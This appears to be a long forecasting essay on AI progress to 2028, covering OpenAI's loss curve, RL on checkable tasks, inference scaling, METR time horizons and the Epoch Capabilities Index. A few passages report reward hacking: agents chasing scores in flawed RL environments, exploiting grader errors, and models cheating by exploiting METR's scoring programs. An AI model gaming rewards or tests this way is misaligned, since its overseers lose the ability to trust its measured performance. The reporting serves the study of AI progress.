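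The two slopes lead to very different forecasts for 2028. At the new rate, OpenAI would take about five or six months to go from 0.76 to the range where Pachocki expects new abilities. Counting from November 2026, it would get there in spring 2027. At the old rate it would take between 2.7 and 3.6 years, which is too late under either meaning of "by 2028".

### A backlog, or something new?

The scaling law doesn't predict a break like this. If compute and methods improve steadily, the curve should bend the other way. So either something sped up in 2026 or something had been slowing progress before then.

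gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a collection of short posts on the forum LessWrong, makes the case for the second. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, while its researchers went on finding improvements and its stock of chips grew. Then, around March 2026, right by METR's breakpoint, came a model code-named Spud. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw guesses that the model behind the mathematics results was GPT-6.2 Astra or shared its pretraining, which puts it five or six months after Spud. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, so there was time for another big run in between. On this account OpenAI fixed its problems with pretraining, applied the saved-up research, and then scaled up quickly because it already had the chips.

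gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but calls it the null hypothesis and thinks METR was wrong to leave it out. OpenAI's own explanation is similar. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and only in smaller part to automation, though AI has made "meaningful design contributions" to the most recent models.

The scaling law allows a rough check on the backlog story, because it can convert a fall in loss into the growth in effective compute that would produce it. Effective compute counts better data and methods as if they were extra chips. The conversion depends on the loss floor, which Pachocki says nobody knows for this dataset, so the table below uses three possible values. It also uses Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent of 0.154. They fitted it to general text rather than code, so only the rough size of the numbers is meaningful.

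| Assumed floor | Growth needed for 0.91 to 0.76 | The same per year, over 3.5 years | Growth needed for 0.76 to 0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6-fold | 1.7-fold | 3-fold |
| 0.5 | 19-fold | 2.3-fold | 8-fold |
| 0.6 | 74-fold | 3.4-fold | 42-fold |

None of the yearly rates is remarkable. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year, not counting improvements in data or methods. Progress from GPT-4 to late 2026 therefore looks ordinary overall, or a little slower. Most of it came in the last nine months of that period, and the slow stretch before then needs explaining at least as much as the recent speedup.

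GPT-4.5 fits this account too. Its loss was 0.876, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on figures Anthropic published. If the floor is 0.5, ten times GPT-4's compute should have lowered the loss to about 0.79. Either OpenAI got much less from that run than it should have, or the old exponent doesn't predict loss well on this dataset. The first would mean that the run had problems, and that fixing them gave OpenAI a one-time gain.

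If gw is right, the slope since February is a poor guide to 2027 and 2028, because a lab can work through a backlog only once. After that, the loss should fall at whatever rate new chips and new ideas allow. That rate could still be well above 0.022 a year, because the flat years were below normal. It could also rise if AI starts to produce pretraining advances, which Pachocki thinks is conceivable as soon as 2027. Extending the line of 0.156 a year to the end of 2028 would be a mistake. It would reach about 0.43, and if the floor is 0.5, the line would have crossed it by the middle of that year.

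### Could the break be a measurement artefact?

The philosopher Toby Ord has warned that the curve's shape may result from how OpenAI measured it. This could happen in several ways, which wouldn't all distort the curve in the same direction.

One is a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, and GPT-4o, released in May 2024, used one of about 200,000. A larger vocabulary has longer tokens, and a longer token is harder to predict because it contains more text. If the new tokens were 3% longer on average, a model as good as GPT-4 would have a loss about 0.03 higher. If OpenAI's chart doesn't correct for this, it leaves out some of the real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The slope before 2026 would then be too shallow, which would exaggerate the break. But a switch in 2024 can't have made the loss fall in 2026.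 Labs could avoid the problem by reporting loss per byte of text instead of per token.

The choice of test text is a more serious worry. OpenAI's codebase is a narrow sample, and the held-out portion is small. The small size probably matters less, because every model is tested on the same text, so an unusually easy or hard passage shifts all their scores together. The narrowness could matter a lot. If OpenAI put more code into its training data in 2026, or code more like its own, the loss on this test would fall faster than the loss on text in general. Pachocki concedes a similar point about GPT-2 and GPT-3, which were trained on so little code that their losses on it are a poor proxy for their general ability. A second curve, measured on ordinary prose, would show how much of the break is specific to code.

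Some evidence from outside OpenAI makes a pure artefact less likely. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft ran MAI-2 Base on the same test with the same tokenizer and reported a loss of 0.819. That is well below GPT-4.5's loss, so a second developer has reached losses that OpenAI did not reach before 2026. This result doesn't show when Microsoft made that progress, though, and Microsoft too may have moved its training data towards code.

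### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic responded on 4 December by publishing the loss curve for the Claude models alongside OpenAI's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was a lead author of the first widely used scaling laws for language models in 2020.

In an update to its analysis, reported by Techkoll, METR says that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. This is partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years before, while OpenAI's was fairly flat until 2026. Because the two companies use different test data, we can compare the shapes of their curves but not their loss levels.

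This roughly fits the backlog explanation, since a lab that had not stalled would have no backlog and its curve would be smoother. But a backlog doesn't explain why Anthropic's loss started falling faster at all. If that change is real, both companies probably benefited from something they had in common, such as new chips, better data or help from AI, and the steeper slope would be more likely to last. It is too early to tell, because we have curves from only two developers and the break in one of them is uncertain.

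Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to IT之家. Outside estimates put GPT-4, released in early 2023, at about 2 × 10^25, so most of the 2026 models used less than five times as much compute. By the scaling law, a fivefold increase removes only about 22% of the loss above the floor. Much of these models' improvement over GPT-4 must therefore come from better data, better methods and training after pretraining.

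### What loss can and cannot say about ability

Loss is a good guide to the capability of models that have only been pretrained. Researchers found that on 74 multiple-choice tasks, a model's perplexity predicted how well it learned from examples in its prompt, regardless of its size. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, which labs can use to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

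A small fall in average loss can reflect a large change in what a model can do. Most tokens in a program are easy to predict, such as the bracket that closes an open one. Suppose that one token in 100 depends on understanding a difficult idea, and that a new model raises the probability it assigns to the correct token in those cases from 1% to 50%. The average loss falls by 0.01 × ln 50, or about 0.04, which is slightly more than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. The new model can now do something the old one couldn't, but a model could achieve the same fall by learning OpenAI's conventions for naming variables, so the average loss alone doesn't show which kind of improvement occurred.

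Pachocki expects that near the floor, where loss falls more slowly, smaller gains will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. This is plausible because easy tokens have little loss left to remove, and what remains is either hard to predict or random. It also makes loss difficult to interpret, because without knowing the floor, nobody can tell whether a slowing curve means that models have stopped improving or that they are close to predicting everything predictable in the text.

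Training after pretraining makes loss a poor predictor of ability. Kaplan's figures, as IT之家 reports them, show almost identical losses for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. Their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number, were 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but was the weaker model.

The two accelerations also happened at different times. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best ECI score to April 2024, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. When the loss began falling faster in 2026, neither the ECI nor METR's index of capabilities showed a matching acceleration, according to Techkoll. Anyone using loss to track capabilities would have missed the 2024 acceleration and overestimated progress in 2026.

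Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR have suggested why benchmark scores rose smoothly while the loss went from flat to steep, and Techkoll describes their explanation. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from writing more before they answer. Benchmarks usually let a model write at length, so better use of those extra tokens raises its scores even if its loss stays the same. OpenAI's progress may have come more from the use of extra tokens while the loss was flat, and more from text prediction once the loss began to fall steeply. The three researchers present this as a hypothesis, in a note that METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports. If it is correct, faster pretraining progress may have been making up for slower gains elsewhere in 2026, and a forecast that added the new slope to the old trend in ability would be too high.

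OpenAI matched each ability on Pachocki's list to a loss after seeing what the model could do, and Pachocki says it was not clear in advance that these abilities would appear at these losses. The model at 0.76 was better at mathematics than its predecessors, but OpenAI was improving RL and inference methods over the same years, and four points are too few to separate the effects of those methods from that of lower loss. The forecast of new abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 extends this pattern without specifying the abilities, so it can't be matched to any of the five thresholds. A lower loss on OpenAI's code would be most informative about automated AI research, which consists largely of code. It would be very weak evidence of whether a model can clear a table or count the lines that meet at a point in a diagram.

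## Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning: the second source of gains

OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and o3, yet o3 could solve math and programming problems that were far too hard for GPT-4. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from the shift to reasoning models. The main method was reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check.

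### How RL on checkable tasks works

The lab gives the model a mathematics problem with a known answer. The model writes, say, 16 solutions, which differ because each token is a random draw from the model's probabilities. A program scores each solution 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Training then makes the tokens in the correct solutions slightly more probable and those in the wrong solutions slightly less probable. The lab repeats this over many thousands of problems.

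The size of each adjustment depends on how an attempt compares with the others at the same problem. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used method, an attempt's "advantage" is

advantage = (its score − the group's mean score) / the standard deviation of the group's scores

If 4 of the 16 solutions are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one is correct, it gets +3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

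The model must therefore solve a problem occasionally before RL can make it do so reliably. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 15% of groups of 16 attempts contain a correct solution, but if the chance is one in 10,000, fewer than 0.2% do. Any early successes have to come from what the model learned before RL. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki describes RL as one of several ways to elicit abilities latent in the pretrained model.

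### Why the reasoning gets longer

The score depends only on the final answer, so the model can write anything before it. Attempts that work through the steps, check a result or abandon a failing approach are correct more often than attempts that answer at once, so training makes those behaviors more probable without anyone having to demonstrate them. When the Chinese lab DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero this way, the average response grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000.

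Longer reasoning helps because a transformer does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token. If a problem needs more steps than fit into one pass through the layers, the model has to spread them over many tokens, using the text it has already written as scratch paper. Users can also use inference compute to have the model make several separate attempts at a problem. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and a checker can recognise a correct answer, 10 attempts are enough 65% of the time and 44 are enough 99% of the time.

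The returns from longer reasoning diminish quickly. Yann Dubois, who co-leads a post-training team at OpenAI, says in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois* that performance rises roughly with the logarithm of thinking time, so doubling the compute may bring only a small gain. GPT-5.5 Pro differed from GPT-5.5 Thinking essentially in how much inference compute OpenAI gave it. Dubois seldom had the patience for Pro, but knew mathematicians who left it running for an hour or two. Charts of these gains can mislead because their horizontal axis is usually logarithmic. As Toby Ord explains in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), a straight line on such a chart means that each equal improvement takes several times as much compute as the one before.

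### GPT-4o and o3

The cleanest public comparison of the two sources of progress comes from the figures that Kaplan published in December 2026. IT之家 gives these losses on OpenAI's code, with scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI:

| Model | Loss | ECI score (Anthropic's version) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

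GPT-4.5, for which OpenAI invested heavily in pretraining, scored 10 points more than GPT-4o. o3 scored 22 points more than GPT-4o with almost no change in loss, and came out only 11 months later. Epoch AI found that models without reasoning training gained about 6 points a year on its own version of the index. At that rate, a 22-point gain would have taken more than three and a half years.

GPT-4o and o3 may have had different pretraining despite their equal loss. OpenAI could have added data that improved o3's mathematics without affecting its loss on code. o3 also uses more inference compute, because it reasons at length before it answers and GPT-4o does not. The 22 points are therefore the joint effect of RL, longer reasoning and any other changes after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits "much of the gain" to RL, and the figures don't support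 a more exact estimate.

### RL curves have ceilings

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for a scaling law for RL. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 53,000 mathematics problems, holding back 1,000 for testing. Every 100 training steps, they had the model try each test problem 16 times and recorded the average pass rate. The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. Individual experiments on the design used up to 16,000 GPU-hours, and the largest run used 100,000.

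The results fitted this formula:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

C is the compute spent on RL, R(C) is the pass rate, and R0 is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, Cmid is the compute that brings half of the possible gain, and B is the steepness. This is the logistic S-curve again, with the logarithm of compute in place of time.

In one comparison, B was about 2 for ScaleRL, the combination of methods that worked best. At that value, a run has made 50% of its possible gain at Cmid, 80% at twice that compute, 94% at four times, and 99% at ten times. In pretraining, ten times the compute removes only about 30% of the loss above the floor. So an RL run goes from rapid improvement to almost none over a fairly narrow range of compute.

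Khatri and colleagues also fitted the formula to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run, and it closely predicted the results of the second 50,000. Nobody can forecast AI progress as a whole this way. A single run is much easier to predict because its model and set of problems are fixed.

Changing either of those can change the ceiling. ScaleRL's ceiling on the 8-billion-parameter model was a pass rate of 0.61. In an earlier test, Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 only by using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its progress at first but raised the ceiling. A much larger model, Llama 4 Scout, had a far higher ceiling and surpassed the small model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), in a section added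 later, calls model size the most important of the factors Khatri and colleagues scaled.

So when a lab pretrains a better model, it can start a new RL curve with a higher ceiling. The fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026 may have helped more than the same fall would have in 2023, when labs did little RL on top of pretraining. RL may also add abilities that the base model lacks. Khatri and colleagues cite an earlier project, ProRL, in which long RL training led a small model to solution strategies that its base model did not have.

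These experiments are small by the standards of leading labs and cover only mathematics and some code. Khatri and colleagues leave for future work RL on long tasks with many actions and a law connecting RL to pretraining compute. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026), from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, addresses the narrower question of how to allocate the compute RL uses to generate attempts.

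OpenAI's models give a rough idea of returns at a larger scale. Khatri and colleagues report that RL compute rose more than tenfold from o1 to o3. The score in Kaplan's data rose by 6.5 points over the same step, compared with 15.5 from GPT-4o to o1. That looks like diminishing returns, although a point near the top of the index may be harder to gain than one lower down. The gain still came quickly, since OpenAI released o3 four months after the full version of o1.

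### Is RL a one-time catch-up?

Labs could increase RL so quickly because they started with so little. DeepSeek's RL run for R1-Zero took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the GPU-hours the company had used for pretraining. Making such a run ten times larger adds only about a third to the total training compute. The next tenfold increase multiplies the total by about 3.5, and the one after that by 8. Once RL takes up most of the training compute, it can grow only as fast as the total, which for leading models grew four- to fivefold a year in Epoch AI's 2024 estimate.

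Some forecasters infer that the faster progress since 2024 was a one-time gain. On this view, RL moved the long-run trend forward by perhaps a year, and progress will return to its older, slower rate once RL compute catches up with pretraining compute. *METR Time Horizons* bases its forecast of a slowdown on this argument.

Ord adds, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, that RL is a poor use of compute. A rough calculation shows why this is plausible. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information, and the model may have to write 10,000 tokens to get it. In pretraining, the model gets a correct answer for every token. At Chinchilla's loss of 1.94, which is 2.8 bits per token, 10,000 tokens of text carry about 28,000 bits that the model had failed to predict. Longer tasks require even more RL compute per score.

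But the number of bits is a crude measure of how useful they are. Most of the 28,000 depend on which of several acceptable words a writer chose, while the single bit from RL indicates whether the solution was right. The comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3 suggests that bits of this second kind can improve a model a great deal, at least if it has had few of them.

The catch-up argument is stronger, because it depends only on arithmetic and budgets. By July 2025, xAI had probably spent nearly as much on RL as on pretraining for Grok 4, so some labs should have used up the cheap increases in RL compute by now. But METR's measurements through November 2026 don't show the expected slowdown, at least on checkable work. One possible reason is that OpenAI's pretraining began to improve quickly just as the easy gains from RL ran out. In that case the argument was right about RL but wrong as a forecast of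 overall progress. Another possible reason is that labs have raised the ceilings of their RL curves with better methods and more varied tasks, which a count of compute leaves out.

### How much of the gain is just higher spending?

A lab pays for training once, but longer reasoning adds to the cost of every answer. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), Ord tried to work out how much of the gain came from RL training and how much from longer reasoning. The paper compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the previous Sonnet, which Ord took to be its base. For each benchmark, Ord plotted the reasoning model's score against the number of tokens it generated, and measured how far the base model's score fell below that line at the base model's much shorter output length. That gap is the gain from RL without extra tokens, and the rest comes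 from longer reasoning.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (percentage points) | Gain from longer reasoning (percentage points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH, the longer reasoning used up to 30 times as many tokens. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had attributed about half of the gain to RL and half to longer reasoning, but they counted the reasoning model with its thinking turned off as using no extra tokens, although it still wrote about twice as much as the base model. Ord's correction is reasonable, but it covers only one early pair of models. The split also doesn't mean that RL was unimportant, because without RL the base model could not have made good use of 30 times as many tokens.

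Whether this kind of progress can continue depends on how its cost compares with the cost of human labor. In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ryan Greenblatt points out that models use more tokens partly because they now do bigger jobs, which would also cost more if people did them. Suppose an expert charges $100 an hour and a model does a one-hour task for $5. If a later model does a 16-hour task for $80, its bill is 16 times higher but still only 5% of the expert's $1,600. This kind of progress can continue indefinitely without making AI uncompetitive.

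If the model's cost rises as a share of the human cost, progress has a limit. Greenblatt suggests that for some easily checked tasks, doubling the time horizon might take eight times the compute. Since the human cost only doubles, a model that started at 5% of it would reach 20% after one doubling, 80% after two and 320% after three.

Greenblatt suspected in early 2026 that most of 2025's progress had been sustainable, with exceptions such as the systems that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The charts in that essay use invented data, so they are not evidence for the idea. OpenAI has reported some savings. Dubois says that GPT-5.5 ran about twice as fast on most tasks, because the software for running it improved and it needed less thinking for the same accuracy. Ord and Greenblatt can both be right, because a cost of a few cents can rise 30-fold and still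 be much less than the cost of an expert.

Extra inference can't fully replace training either. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that performance levels off beyond a certain number of tokens, and that models with more training compute score higher at any inference budget. To match a model trained with ten times the compute, a user has to spend about 25 times as much on inference.

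GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* notes that if progress depends on inference, the first human-level systems will cost more, and developers will be able to run fewer copies of each. Legg's test for minimal AGI sets no price limit, so a very expensive system could pass it. Cost would matter much more for automated AI research, where a lab needs many copies working at once to replace its staff.

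### Work that is hard to grade

RL on checkable tasks needs an automatic score for every attempt. A program can test code in seconds, but no program can judge reliably whether legal advice is sound or a research question is worth asking. In 2025 Sholto Douglas of Anthropic told Patel, in *How Does Claude 4 Think?*, that RL could bring models to expert performance "given the right feedback loop". He said researchers had shown this conclusively only in mathematics and competitive programming. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it found may not extend to tasks whose results are harder to verify.

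Labs have tried to get around this by using other models or human experts as graders. Experts are slow and expensive, and a grading model can make errors that the model in training learns to exploit. According to IT之家, Kaplan warns that flawed RL environments can directly lead agents to chase scores. Long tasks are also hard to learn from, even when the final result is easy to check. Sixteen attempts at a day-long task yield only 16 scores, and none of them shows which of the thousands of actions along the way were mistakes.

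Dubois says these methods began to work outside contests in late 2025 and early 2026. OpenAI had built its RL algorithms for o1 and o3 around problems with definite answers, then adapted them to ordinary work, with usefulness to the user as the goal. Dubois says its models became reliable enough around December 2025 for OpenAI's staff to trust them with a significant part of their work.

A small improvement in reliability can make a big difference on long jobs. If a model has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake at each step, it has an even chance of getting through 69 steps. Cutting the error rate to 0.5% doubles that to 138 steps. This may be why steady progress felt sudden to users, who notice only when a model can finish a whole job.

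The evidence that RL now works on messy tasks is thin. It comes mainly from OpenAI, and Dubois's main example is real-world coding, where tests can still catch many errors. GPT-5.5, code-named Spud, also had better pretraining than its predecessors, so RL can't account for all of its improvement. Models still did poorly on METR's test of judgment in November.

For automated AI research, labs can use RL to train models to write and run experiments, because software can check much of that work. Training models to choose which experiments to run is harder, because the value of a choice may not be clear for months. RL is even less suited to the fast learning LeCun demands, since it typically takes thousands of attempts to improve a skill.

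## Measured ability: task length, benchmark indexes and real work

To estimate when AI might reach any of the five thresholds, forecasters need a measure of ability that covers many models over several years, which loss and the curve of a single RL run don't provide. They mostly use METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's ECI. In 2026 OpenAI and Google also started to publish how often their AI agents (models that use tools to do a job on their own) complete real research tasks. The agents do much worse on those tasks than on METR's.

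### How METR computes a time horizon

Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They took tasks from two test suites, RE-Bench and HCAST, and added 66 new, shorter ones. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score the results.

METR pays skilled people, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can with the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates.

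METR then runs the model six times on each task, which comes to about 1,000 attempts. Human reviewers check any attempt in which the model may have cheated, for instance by exploiting the scoring program. Finally METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon (the task length at which its chance of success is one half), and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve is a logistic in the logarithm of t, so doubling a task's length changes the odds of success by the same factor whether the task starts at one hour or eight. The 80% horizon is h/4^(1/k). This logistic describes how one model's success varies with task length, and is separate from the sigmoid that Ge and colleagues fitted to progress over time.

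The curve can be shallow. The Decoder reported horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, which give a k of about 0.58. With those values, the model would complete a third of 16-hour tasks but fail about one five-minute task in 12. Extending the curve to 99% success gives a horizon of about 7 seconds. This extrapolation goes far outside the data, and METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them.

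Claude Mythos Preview has a 50% horizon of about 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 4 hours, so k is about 1. Between the two models, the 50% horizon roughly tripled and the 80% horizon grew about ninefold. METR's change of task suite in January may explain some of that difference. If most of the difference is real, reliability on this kind of task improved faster in early 2026 than the 50% horizon, which is the figure usually reported.

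A horizon measures the difficulty of a task, though people often misread it as the time a model can work unattended. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A series of short tasks does not count as a long one. METR counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each solve one. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

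### The doubling time and its noise

METR's estimates of how fast horizons grow have risen with each major update:

| Published | What the estimate covers | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Models since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| January 2026 | Models since 2019, larger task suite | 6.4 months | 3.6-fold |
| January 2026 | Models since 2023, larger task suite | 4.3 months | 6.9-fold |
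| November 2026 | New TH2 tasks, many of them much longer | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

Part of the change from 7 months to 3.6 comes from the choice of period. The two estimates that start in 2019 are almost the same, because both include the slower early years. Kwa and colleagues noticed a possible speedup in 2024, but had only six models to support it. Enough models have come out since then that the speedup is hard to dismiss, at least for this type of task.

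Individual measurements are still very rough. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.7 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the November rate. David Rein of METR, quoted by Lee, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Estimates for older models have also changed. The horizon for o3 was 92 minutes in METR's published list and is about 110 in the abstract of Kwa and colleagues' paper. But when METR re-estimated 14 models on its larger suite in January, most new figures fell within the old intervals.

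A trend through many models is more reliable than any one point on it. If horizons appear to double every 3.6 months for two years, that is 6.7 doublings. If the last measurement is four times too high, the real number is 4.7 and the real doubling time is 5.1 months, which is still clearly shorter than METR's original 7 months.

### Extending the trend to 2028

An extrapolation also needs a starting point, and METR's older suite stopped giving reliable figures at 16 hours. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, who used Anthropic's version of the ECI to put the best available models at 30 to 40 hours. This appears to be a 50% horizon, since Naam's other figures imply about 9 hours at 80%. Starting from 35 hours in early December 2026, the trend gives:

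| Doubling time | By 1 January 2028 | By the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 12 times longer: 420 hours, about 10 working weeks | 120 times longer: 4,200 hours, about 2 working years |
| 7 months | 3.6 times longer: 126 hours, about 3 working weeks | 12 times longer: 420 hours, about 10 working weeks |

Which deadline "by 2028" refers to matters as much here as the growth rate. The horizon reaches ten working weeks by the first deadline at the fast rate, and by the second at the slow rate. An error in the starting point matters less, because if today's horizon is really 17 hours, it reaches each figure in the table only one doubling time later.

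The slow rate looks unlikely for the next year or so because it fits the whole period since 2019 better than it fits recent progress. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, assumed a similar rate in early 2026 and within a month called the resulting forecasts much too conservative.

Even a horizon of two working years would not directly meet any of the five thresholds. METR describes its two-hour tasks as work that a new hire or freelancer unfamiliar with the project could do in two hours. It also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. It has found similar exponential trends in other domains, but with horizons at different levels.

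A domain where the horizon is a hundredth of the software one is 6.6 doublings behind. If those trends stay parallel and horizons double every 3.6 months, models would reach today's software level in that domain in two years, around the end of 2028. If doubling takes 7 months, they would need almost four years. AI could therefore do very long software projects by 2028 and still fall well short of doing most knowledge work.

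### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Measuring a time horizon requires human completion times, which are expensive to collect. Ordinary benchmarks don't require them, but each is useful for only a few years, because at first every model scores close to zero and later they all score close to the maximum. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale so that models can be compared over a longer period.

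The statistics come from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI describes a version for individual mathematics questions, and the ECI uses the same kind of formula with whole benchmarks:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With a = 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty answers correctly half the time, and a model two units stronger does so 88% of the time. A computer finds the values of θ, a and b that best reproduce all the known results. Two models that share no benchmark can still be compared if other models link them, in much the way that a chess rating compares players who have never met.

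Epoch AI then rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. On any one benchmark, a ten-point gain on this scale always multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor. The zero point is arbitrary, though, so GPT-5's 15% higher score does not mean it is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Steady growth in the ECI therefore goes with exponential growth in time horizon. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025. By the rule, these rates would double the horizon every 4.3 and 3.7 months. Those doubling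 times are close to METR's own estimates but don't independently confirm them, because the rule comes from models that METR measured.

At these rates, the top score would rise another 29 to 34 points by the end of 2028, about one and a half times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Nobody has established what ECI score would correspond to any of the five thresholds, so the index is more useful for checking whether progress has sped up than for estimating when AGI will arrive.

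Epoch AI tested for a speedup in April 2026. It fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that goes to infinity on a finite date, to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from the WeirdML benchmark. It fitted each curve to only the early data, checked its predictions for the following six months, then added the next data point and repeated. Unlike Ge and colleagues' comparison, this tests how well each curve forecasts.

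On the first three measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for non-reasoning models. Several steadily accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a growth rate. The two lines imply that the pace changed once, while an accelerating curve such as a hyperbola implies that progress will keep speeding up, and these give very different forecasts for 2028.

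WeirdML, the one measure that showed no acceleration, allows a model only five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL has not focused on working under such tight limits. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a speedup. If the first explanation is right, progress has sped up mainly on the kinds of work that labs have trained for, and may be closer to its older pace on other work. That would matter most for Legg's minimal AGI, which allows no gaps, even on tasks that no lab has trained for.

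### What METR's tasks leave out

Some critics think we can infer little about the economy from the METR chart. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences between METR's tasks and real jobs, and METR had already pointed out most of them. A program must be able to score each task, which rules out much work that requires judgment. The model never has to cooperate or compete with anyone. Few of the tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and a single mistake ruins the whole attempt on very few of them.

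In METR's original study, AI agents did worse on messier tasks. Code that no maintainer would accept can still pass every test, and in follow-up work, agents scored substantially lower when METR judged all of their work instead of relying on an automatic score.

Witkin also objects that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people. If their times were all five times too long, every horizon would shrink to a fifth, but the doubling time would stay the same. Any date projected from the trend would then come 2.3 doublings later, or a little over eight months at the fast rate. An error that varied with task length would be worse, because it would change the doubling time. This could happen on long tasks, where many people probably fail and METR averages only the times of those who succeed.

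Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis have made a more basic objection. They argue that the time a person needs is a poor guide to how hard a task is for a machine, so no single length can describe what a model can do. METR's results for GPT-5 partly support them. Its horizon, the task length at which it is expected to succeed about half the time, was a little over two hours. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so something other than length decided the outcome for most of them.

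This objection weakens the time horizon as a prediction for any particular job more than it weakens the trend. Task length does predict average success across a fixed set of tasks, and models complete longer tasks than they used to. But the objection is a strong reason not to apply METR's number to kinds of work that its tasks don't cover. The trend is nearly irrelevant to Legg's test and LeCun's, because both concern things that people find quick and easy.

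### Tests of judgment and open-ended research

In METR's November update (Kinniment et al.), models failed to design a useful evaluation and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

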